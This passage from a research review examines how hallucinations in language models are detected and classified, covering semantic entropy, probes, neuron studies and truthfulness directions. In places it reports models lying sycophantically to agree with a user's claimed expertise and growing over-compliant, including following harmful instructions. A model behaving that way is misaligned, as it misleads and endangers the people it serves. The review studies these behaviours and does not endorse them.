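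In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time it was asked, and semantic entropy correctly flagged the answer. In another, it wrongly flagged an answer about the launch of a television service because some replies gave the full date and others only the year. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of .79, while three alternatives, including P(True) and a probe, scored .69 or .70.

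Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", not every hallucination. They defined confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. This excludes answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions. It also excludes lies told for a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. They thought it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms under the word "hallucination".

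*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on misconceptions, which it was not meant to detect. With five answers per question on TruthfulQA, wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, as expected (.115 versus .060), but the two groups overlapped so much that the AUC was only .58.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that researchers have trained to predict semantic entropy from a single response. These probes remove the need to ask the model the same question ten times, but a probe that learns to predict disagreement between answers should miss myths just as semantic entropy does.

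### A good average with a blind spot

A detector can miss one kind of error completely and still get a good overall score. Suppose a test set contains 100 wrong answers:

| Kind of error | Number | Flagged | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed facts | 70 | 65 | 93% |
| Invented papers | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Repeated myths | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All errors | 100 | 83 | 83% |

The detector's good result in the bottom row depends on the mix of errors in the set. If the set had contained 40 guesses, 10 invented papers and 50 myths, the same detector would have caught about 46% of the errors.

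AUC has the same weakness. If every kind of error is compared with the same right answers, the overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of error, weighted by how many errors of that kind there are. A high AUC on a mixed set is therefore no evidence that hallucination is one property, so the researcher has to score each kind separately.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, did this for errors that repeat and errors that vary. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, and if it was wrong, they generated 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted the error as repeated if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested several detectors on four open models, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUCs.

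| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | .65–.86 | .46–.63 |
| P(True) | .67–.85 | .53–.75 |
| Semantic entropy | .82–.92 | .36–.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | .86–.92 | .69–.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | .86–.96 | .75–.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no disagreement. Its score can even fall below .5, since some right answers vary and so get a higher entropy than the repeated errors. The drop for the probes is more informative, because they don't compare repeated answers and still had more trouble separating these errors from right answers.

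A mixed test set could easily hide a detector's poor performance on repeated errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUC of .92 on varying errors and .52 on repeated ones. If a tenth of the errors were repeated, the overall AUC would be about .88.

The mix of errors seems to change as models grow. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from semantic entropy's success that arbitrary errors were a main category of mistake. That conclusion was reasonable for Llama 2 and its contemporaries, but it may be less true of stronger models.

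A result from Tan and colleagues suggests that many repeated errors are quirks of one model rather than popular myths. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Myths that are common in human text should turn up in both models more often than that. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the Llama model is five times larger and probably knows more of the answers.

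Tan and colleagues used this to improve detection by having a second model read the first model's answer and training another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUC on repeated errors to between .81 and .93 when the training and test questions came from the same set. But the second model was usually larger, so the gain may only reflect its ability to answer the questions correctly. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one on the science questions, the best combination used only the larger model's activations.

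### Certainty without ignorance

A model might repeat an error because it has learned the wrong fact. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which a model has the right fact but still gives a wrong answer with certainty. They started with the earlier test for separating ignorance from error and kept only questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked those questions again with two prompts that might cause a mistake. One told the story of Bob's exam, and the other was written in the voice of a child asking for help with a school project.

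They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word or word-piece, the gap between that probability and the next most likely candidate's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold.

That figure alone doesn't establish a special kind of error, because any imperfect detector misses some errors. Comparing the two prompts gives better evidence. For Llama on TriviaQA, using the probability measure, the high-certainty errors under one prompt overlapped by 27% with those under the other, compared with about 4% for errors drawn at random. Simhi and colleagues took this as a sign that these errors are systematic, though some overlap would be expected anyway, since a model's certainty depends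 partly on the question.

Training models to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of these errors had a probability of at least .5 in the base version of Mistral, and about 20% had a probability of at least .9 in the instruction-trained version. The models are small, and the prompts were chosen because they cause errors, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they do show that a model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one, so errors can't be divided into uncertain ones caused by ignorance and certain ones caused by myths. A detector that measures uncertainty will miss these certain errors on known facts.

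### Sorting errors by rewording the question

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of detectors by type of error. It first audits 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, even if the model sounded unsure, and the rest used the word for unfaithfulness or inconsistency.

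Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as an important way to classify hallucinations, and no other distinction got more votes.

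Few papers test for that distinction. According to the audit's full list, 48 of the 91 papers concluded that fully fixing errors would require outside knowledge or retraining. Only seven of those 48 had checked whether the errors persisted when the wording changed, though the check may not have applied to some of the others.

Kim and colleagues built their own classification on this check. They used questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five settings for randomness. The results determined the label:

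- **Correctable:** at least one version of the question produced the right answer.
- **Uncertain:** no version produced the right answer, and at least one led the model to express doubt.
- **Persistent:** every version produced a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

They count only two kinds of error as hallucinations. They call persistent errors "confabulations" and correctable errors "semantic illusions". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean nearly the opposite, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

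They labeled the errors twice, first with instructions that only asked for an answer, then with an added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked the methods' authors to run the experiments. The table covers the seven methods that use uncertainty.

| | Persistent | Correctable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
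| **First labeling** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average hallucination score | .54 | .43 | .61 |
| Missed by detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Corrected, once detected | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| **With "I don't know" invited** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average hallucination score | .42 | .42 | .57 |
| Missed by detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, once detected | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

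The detectors gave their highest scores to the uncertain group, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination at all. But the scores varied across the seven methods, with standard deviations of .20 to .25 in the first labeling, larger than any gap between groups. The correction results are clearer because 29.5% and 3.9% differ by 25.6 points and both standard deviations are under 8 points.

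The table omits the methods that supply outside knowledge. Only these methods corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%. They still did better on correctable errors, perhaps because the information they supplied was often not the fact the model lacked.

Performance also depended on the kind of signal a detector used. Detectors based on stated confidence did best on the uncertain group and worst on persistent errors. Those based on the model's internals did better on persistent errors than the other uncertainty signals, which fits the finding that performance on repeated errors fell less for probes than for semantic entropy. Each kind of signal includes only two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one kind, so the ranking is tentative.

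### Problems with the labels

Detectors missed 50.4% of persistent errors once models could say "I don't know". The detectors saw only the original question both with and without that option, so the option changed which errors were labeled persistent, not how hard they were to detect. Most errors that had counted as persistent moved to the uncertain group, leaving only 4% of all errors in the persistent group.

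A rough calculation supports this. Combining the persistent and uncertain groups, weighted by size, gives the share of never-corrected errors that detectors missed:

First labeling: (.36 × 34.2% + .02 × 22.9%) / .38 ≈ 34%

Second labeling: (.04 × 50.4% + .32 × 30.8%) / .36 ≈ 33%

Overall detection of these errors barely changed. The 50.4% figure applies to a small set of errors that the model asserted under every wording, even when allowed to admit doubt. Detectors that look for doubt unsurprisingly did badly on them.

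A question is labeled uncertain if the model expresses doubt about any version of it, even if the model answered the original question with full confidence. In the second labeling, many of the "uncertain" errors were probably such confident wrong answers. By Kim and colleagues' definition, an answer like this is a hallucination when a user sees it. A detector should flag it, so the high scores for this group don't necessarily mean that the detector failed.

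The correctable label can include lucky guesses. Suppose a model doesn't know an answer but has a 5% chance of guessing it each time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

10 rewordings: 1 − .95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

30 rewordings: 1 − .95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Trying several instructions and settings for each rewording further raises the chance of a lucky right answer. Kim and colleagues tested whether the rewordings gave hints by measuring whether they made the right answer more probable, and found almost no effect. This rules out leaked answers, but the model could still have guessed correctly by chance.

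This worry is realistic because the median correctable question got a right answer on only 17% of rewordings with Gemma and 13% with Llama. If the rule had required right answers on more than half of the rewordings, at least half of the correctable questions would have lost the label. The model probably stores the answers to some of these questions but rarely retrieves them, and it may lack the answers to others and have gotten them right by chance.

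An error can also be wrongly labeled persistent, because an untried rewording might have worked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their rate of persistent errors as an upper limit. They found that labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30 (about .8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A more basic objection is that the study is circular, because it defines persistent errors as those that no rewording corrects, so correction methods seem bound to fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rewordings only to assign labels. The methods they tested received the original question, not the rewordings or labels. The gap also appeared for methods that don't rely on rewording, such as those that adjust the model's internal processing.

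This reply answers the charge that the methods had inside information, but it doesn't make the gap surprising. An answer that changes from wrong to right when someone rephrases the question is already close to changing, so almost any disturbance might correct it. Simply asking one of the rewordings at random would, by definition, correct none of the persistent errors, but it would correct a typical correctable one 13% to 17% of the time. The published rate of 29.5% is about twice that, so the methods seem to add something, but part of the difference between 29.5% and 3.9% comes from how the groups were formed.

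The labels don't correspond to the four failures either. A persistent error could come from ignorance or from a myth, as with the model that always warns about knuckles. The study is good evidence that a method can correct some wrong answers more easily than others, but weaker evidence about what caused them.

### Detectors that disagree with one another

Researchers should check that detectors agree on one failure before asking whether a detector works on several. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who call hallucination detection a "mirage" in the subtitle of *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six types of automatic measure. They used four datasets and 37 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The measures included overlap with a reference text, a classifier trained on dialogue, and GPT-4 as a judge. Most of the datasets test unfaithfulness, and one is TruthfulQA.

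The measures mostly correlated weakly or not at all with one another, even on the same responses. On one group of dialogues, a measure of factual consistency correlated negatively, to a moderate degree, with GPT-4's verdicts. Agreement with human labels also varied. The trained classifier scored .83 on one set of dialogues and .49 on another, where chance was about .50 to .56. GPT-4 was the most dependable, with an average of .74.

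The "mirage" is the apparent agreement between some measures. On two of the dialogue sets, two measures overlapped in more than 80% of their correct verdicts, but Kulkarni and colleagues found that both had labeled every response a hallucination. Most responses in those sets were hallucinations, so these labels were usually correct, and the two measures always agreed. A researcher who saw only the overlap might mistake it for convergent validity.

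The measures scored the same responses for the same fault, so their low agreement suggests that some of them are poor. It isn't evidence that hallucination is several properties. Part of the disagreement arose because Gemma models often declined to answer, and those responses scored badly on the overlap measure but well with the classifier and GPT-4.

### Test sets that give the answer away

Test data can also make detectors look better than they are. The builders of many test sets asked a model to write wrong answers on purpose, or took pairs of right and wrong answers from a reference list, instead of collecting errors that a model made naturally. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared the two kinds of test set. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hallucinations with the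 share of hallucinations the detector caught. A detector they trained on labeled examples scored .996 on HaluEval, whose errors a model wrote on request. The same type of detector scored .67 and .66 on two sets of natural errors.

Chen and colleagues built one of those sets, TRIVIA+, themselves. It has 3,224 answers from three models, each based on a supplied document. Several people labeled each answer because individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time in training, but the labels are still imperfect. No detector reached .70 on TRIVIA+, and all of them did worse when the document was longer than 5,000 characters. The set tests only unfaithfulness, so it can't show whether the same detectors would catch a myth.

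*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found a related fault on a larger scale, comparing 22 detectors on six datasets with up to 12 open models. In four of the datasets, the text given to the model already contained the candidate answers. A control that compared only the wording of right and wrong answers reached an AUC of .98 on HaluEval. One probe scored .96 on HaluEval in its usual form, but only .62 when the model had to write its own answers.

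The same control scored .69 on TruthfulQA, compared with .75 for an existing probe called SAPLMA and .73 for DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe. So wording could account for most of the two probes' performance there. The same doubt applies to the probes in *The Confidence Manifold*, which scored .77 to .92 on TruthfulQA. TurnTrout's decision tree had already shown how much the wording of that benchmark's answers reveals about which ones are correct.

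Another detector in *PARALLAX* measured how much a model's activations varied across ten answers. Its AUC on TruthfulQA was .27, so it usually rated false answers as safer than true ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that models repeat myths confidently, so their activations vary little. That fits the pattern for semantic entropy, but the detector included a trained classifier, which should have learned to associate low variation with false answers. The result could therefore also come from a fault in the experiment.

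Two datasets in *PARALLAX*, HaluBench and RAGTruth, had no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, the same two probes reached .91 with Llama 3.3 70B and averaged .88 across the 12 models, while a detector based on repeated answers scored .54. On RAGTruth, which tests faithfulness to supplied documents, the probes scored .46 and .47. If they had detected a general sign of hallucination, they should have worked on both datasets.

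Some of these figures may be unreliable because the paper contradicts itself. The text gives a range of .43 to .57 for every detector on RAGTruth, but the main results include a .39 and a .78. The text also describes the wording control as no better than chance on HaluBench, but the results list .77. The contrast between the two datasets is large enough that it remains clear despite these discrepancies, though some of the probes' success on HaluBench may again come from wording. Probes also transferred poorly between most of the datasets, so it is unclear what they detect inside the model.

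A detector's score can depend as much on who labels the errors as on where the errors come from. Chen and colleagues scored one detector, an AI judge given a few worked examples, against two sets of labels for the same TRIVIA+ answers. Its F1 was .69 against the human labels and .93 against labels from another AI judge. The two judges presumably made many of the same mistakes, a method effect of the kind Campbell and Fiske described. If a study used one AI judge to label myths, guesses and invented citations, a detector could appear to catch all three because it made the same mistakes as the judge.

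## Looking for a shared cause inside the model

To find out why a model makes errors, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. A detector that caught every kind of error still wouldn't show the cause. Correlations across models wouldn't either, because a weak or strong correlation between two failures doesn't establish whether they share a mechanism.

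Some researchers train probes to find activations that differ between right and wrong answers. Others change the activations to see whether the answers change, a technique called steering. A probe can't identify a cause on its own, because the activations it detects may accompany errors without causing them.

Both methods need access to a model's internals, so the studies use open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. None of them is close to the leading models of 2026.

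### A few neurons that predict wrong answers

The best evidence for a common cause comes from Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They studied individual neurons, the small units that each add something to the output of one of the model's layers. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model TriviaQA questions ten times each. Keep 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without declining.
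2. Mark the words in each response that contain the answer, using GPT-4o.
3. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output at those words. If *h* is the layer's output and *h*ⱼ is the part that comes from neuron *j*, the contribution is ‖*h*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖.
4. Train a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero.

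The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-Neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier kept roughly nine of about 459,000 candidate neurons, or 0.02 per thousand.

Gao and colleagues then tested the classifier on other questions without retraining it. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a classifier built on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score 50.

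| Model | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

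In the last column, which matters most here, neurons chosen for their link to wrong trivia answers also picked out fabrications, such as naming the manufacturer of a medicine that doesn't exist. They did so better than random neurons in five of the six models. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, scored below chance.

But questions about invented things may be an easy test. The only good response to a question about a nonexistent medicine is to express doubt or decline, so good and bad responses are presumably worded quite differently. In Mistral 7B, they could be distinguished 81% of the time using even random neurons. A fairer test would compare made-up answers with true answers of the same form.

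### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3. They suspected that the neurons reflect "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, guessing an unknown birthday is one example of a broader habit. They measured four others:

- answering a question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers
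- accepting false information in the prompt, such as a made-up claim about Marie Curie
- dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it
- following harmful instructions

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points, tripling the neurons' activity instead of switching them off raised compliance by about 7 to 9 points. The rise wasn't always steady, and Gemma 3 4B became less likely to give in when doubted at the highest scaling factors.

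This is decent evidence that the neurons affect the model's behavior, but it also raises a problem of discriminant validity, because neurons that make a model more willing to help with weapons aren't specific to hallucination. If over-compliance is the common cause, hallucination is one part of a wider property, and tests of hallucination should correlate with tests of flattery and compliance with harmful requests.

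In the test with false information in the prompt, a model that repeats the made-up claim about Marie Curie is faithful to its source. Turning the neurons up therefore reduces hallucination in the older, document-based sense but increases it in the newer sense. A single cause that affects the two kinds of hallucination in opposite directions would make them negatively correlated.

None of the four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. Later studies did measure that.

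### Two attempts to repeat the result

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers of the same kind on six subjects (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in code) and tested each one on all six. Across five models, the classifiers averaged an AUC of .783 on the subject they were trained on and .563 on the others. Switching off the hallucination neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

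They concluded that hallucination has no single neural signature. The data don't support a conclusion that broad, because they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. In the finance task, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code task, it judges whether a program has a security flaw. Few people would call a mistake on either task a hallucination. The classifiers from *H-Neurons* transferred between sets of short factual questions, which are much more alike.

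Answer format may also explain some of the pattern. The classifiers transferred best between law and science, with AUCs of .70 and .72, compared with an average of .55 for all the other pairs. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects involve structured logical reasoning. But both tests are also multiple choice, so this could be another method effect.

The most recent study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), used Gemma 3 4B, one of the six original models, and a medical version of it. Detection held up well on biomedical questions (AUC .97 for the original Gemma) and on trivia (.81), but was weak on questions people had typed into Google (.63).

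The selected neurons varied between question sets. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, the trivia and Google sets shared one, and no neuron appeared in all three. The selection method makes such differences likely even if there is only one mechanism, so they are weak evidence for separate ones.

Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The penalty is

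|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|

which equals 1 whether one neuron takes all the weight or they share it. Small accidents in the data then decide which neuron survives. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets, 19 correlated above .7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. A classifier trained on the Google questions also scored .81 on the biomedical ones, although the two sets had no selected neurons in common. Comparing lists of neurons is therefore a poor way to decide whether two failures share a cause.

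The steering results are harder to interpret. Switching off the nine trivia neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If those neurons caused hallucination, accuracy should have gone up. Cavus and colleagues take the drop to confirm a causal effect because it was statistically significant. But switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop might have nothing to do with the chosen neurons.

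The original claim could still be right. Cavus and colleagues marked refusals as incorrect, so if switching off the neurons made Gemma less compliant, it might have declined more questions and scored lower for that reason. As with the benchmark scores, counting wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Other researchers looked for the point at which a model detects that it lacks information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to ideas a person can recognise.

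Researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features inside the models were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, the best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called *20 Angry Men*, while the best "known" feature responded to the real Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*.

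Steering with these features changed how often the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer. It normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities, but boosting the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Preventing the model from writing to that feature sharply reduced refusals. Boosting the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

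Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact, some of its components attend to the name in the question and copy information from it. These components attended less to unknown names, and boosting the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known ones. The feature therefore seems to promote refusal and suppress recall.

This is the clearest evidence that ignorance and fabrication can share a cause. A real but obscure player and an invented one pose the same problem for the model, and one signal affects its response to both. In a side experiment in HalluHard, models hallucinated more about obscure real things than about made-up ones. The signal could also explain this result, since a rarely seen name may still register as known.

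But the signal depends on a name in the question. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting an argument hasn't given an unfamiliar name, and the model invents the case name itself. The signal is even less likely to help with misconceptions. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, both knuckles and arthritis are familiar, so an "unknown" feature has nothing to respond to.

### Error probes that don't transfer

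Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made the best-known case that hallucinations have several causes. They first improved the probes by reading activations at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, instead of at the end of the response. In Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised the AUC on TriviaQA from .71 to .85.

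Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the others. Most scored above .5, but a much simpler detector, which uses the model's lowest raw score for any word-piece in the answer, did about as well in most cases. The probes' scores are therefore weak evidence of a general error signal. The probes did better than the simpler detector mainly when the training and test datasets involved similar tasks, such as answering factual questions. They concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truth instead of a universal one.

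Orgad and colleagues counted an AUC of .2 as .8, so a signal still counted when its direction was reversed. This scoring favored the probes, which makes their failure more convincing.

Subtracting the simple detector's score may remove too much, though. If uncertainty is the common cause of many errors, then low confidence is how it would show up, and a probe that detected it in every task would get no credit. The same objection applied to holding general ability constant. It makes sense to check where confidence works before removing it:

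| Detector, for Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence within the answer | .75 | .53 | .71 |
| Probe trained on the same task | .85 | .92 | .92 |

Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes when it interprets pronouns. In one example, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design", and the model has to work out that "she" is the developer. Wrong answers based on stereotypes are probably the closest thing in these ten datasets to imitative misconceptions, because they follow a pattern common in human text. The model's confidence detected these errors poorly, although a probe trained on them did very well. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, confidence scored .61 on Winobias and .79 on TriviaQA.

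So errors on facts and sums may share a signal of uncertainty that errors from stereotypes mostly lack. This fits the earlier finding that detectors miss confident errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because Winobias, the stereotype task, also differs from the other tasks in format, with two possible answers to every question.

Orgad and colleagues also tried to predict the kind of error from the activations. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by how the answers varied. Across four models, probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUCs of .84 to .90. The AUCs were only .59 to .67 for questions that usually drew the same wrong answer, a group that would include most popular myths.

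### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both general and specific signals. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction (such as Frodo carrying the ring to Mordor) and ethical judgements.

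They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so they labeled true statements as lies.

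In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUC fell to about .55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them.

On inverted lying, where the labels are reversed, a probe that responded only to literal truth would have scored near 0, and one that responded only to whether the model was breaking the user's expectations would have scored near 1. The probes scored .55, so they did neither reliably.

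Ying and colleagues also found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer from the directions of the probes. A probe is a list of weights, *w*, and so points in some direction in the space of activations. With Σ as the covariance of the activations in the test data, they measured the similarity of probes A and B as

*w*ᴀᵀΣ*w*ʙ / √((*w*ᴀᵀΣ*w*ᴀ)(*w*ʙᵀΣ*w*ʙ))

This formula explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle between the directions. The 98% is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own task, any probe whose scores correlate with B's will do well there too. The lower figure shows that two probes can point in quite different directions and still give similar scores, so a wide angle between them is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

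Training a model to be an assistant seems to change how closely these signals are related. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for four of the five kinds of truth scored .74 on sycophantic lying before that training and .62 after it. Two failures might therefore share a signal in one version of a model but not in the next.

### Why failed transfer proves little

A small example shows how a probe can fail to transfer even when a general signal exists. Suppose a model has three features:

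- *G* is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, in every task.
- *A* is 3 for true answers and −3 for false ones in task A. In task B it varies at random, with a standard deviation of 3.
- *B* does the reverse. It tracks truth in task B and varies at random in task A.

A simple probe weights each feature by how much its average differs between true and false answers. When trained on task A, the probe learns the score *G* + 3*A*. In task B, *G* still differs by 2 points between true and false answers, enough to separate them perfectly on its own, but 3*A* adds random noise with a standard deviation of 9. The probe's AUC is therefore about .56, close to what Ying and colleagues found for lying.

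It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see a shared signal where there is none. If we remove *G*, the tasks have nothing in common, but a single probe trained on both can still learn the score *A* + *B*. This score separates true from false answers by 6 points in either task, with noise of only 3, which gives an AUC of about .92. A probe that works on every task after joint training may therefore have combined unrelated signals.

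Testing on a kind of error absent from training is more informative, but it takes many kinds of training data. In the version of the example with *G*, a probe trained on three tasks would reach only about .61 on a new one, while a probe trained on 30 would reach about .81. This fits an earlier result that Ying and colleagues cite, in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new ones.

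Ying and colleagues have better evidence than joint training alone provides. They repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets, removed the direction it had found and trained another. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate on every dataset. After removing the general directions, they could still find others that worked on one kind of truth and were near chance on the rest. This shows that more general and more specific signals coexist. The general signals could still be sums of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues themselves suggest.

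### The general direction in steering

If a general direction were a common cause, pushing the model along it should make its answers more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Their score was the change in

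log *P*(right) − log *P*(wrong)

Directions specific to one kind of truth made the right answer about 5% more likely, on average, relative to the wrong one, while the general direction made it about 7% less likely.

This result fits the barometer comparison, since a direction can be a good guide to whether statements are true without helping to cause the model to produce them. If the same holds for hallucination, a single detector could work on every type of failure even if each type has its own cause.

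This was a single experiment with small effects, and its questions tested only factual knowledge. The general direction also includes whatever the model uses to represent flattery, and the direction specific to flattery did even more damage. The general direction might have done better on a test that also counted flattery. But nobody has yet shown that steering along one direction reduces several kinds of hallucination at once.

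### Layers, wording and difficulty

Whether a probe transfers can also depend on choices unrelated to the type of error. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four small models. They mostly report results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

A probe trained on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" could tell true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it was wrong almost every time from layer 4 to layer 10. In the middle layers it worked on both. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 could conclude that the model represents truth in opposite ways for the two kinds of statement, while one who looked at layer 20 could conclude that it represents truth the same way in both.

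Difficulty also mattered. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored .57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored .82. The subject and the knowledge required were the same, but the longer lists required the model to keep count. The researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of this difficulty from that of the statements' length.

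Probes sometimes transferred to a completely different subject. A probe trained on one-step sums scored .96 on simple statements about cities. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement raised the score to 1.0 and also made probes trained on two-step sums transfer well.

These results make Vaddi and Vaddi's low transfer figures harder to interpret, because their six subjects differ in difficulty and wording as well as in content. A comparison of the four failures would have the same problem if the requests for citations were longer than the myth questions.

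### Comparing the four failures directly

The main limit of this evidence is that no study compares the four failures side by side. The table shows how far each study covers them.

| Study | Falsehood and ignorance | Imitative misconception | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Factual questions, with the two mixed together | Not tested separately | Questions about invented things |
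| Vaddi and Vaddi | Wrong answers in six subjects | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cavus and colleagues | Factual questions, mixed | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Mostly ignorance | Not tested | Invented names in the question |
| Orgad and colleagues | Wrong answers in ten datasets, mixed | Gender stereotypes, at best | Not tested separately |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements, and lying | Not tested separately | Not tested |
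| Poulis and colleagues | True and false statements | Not tested | Not tested |

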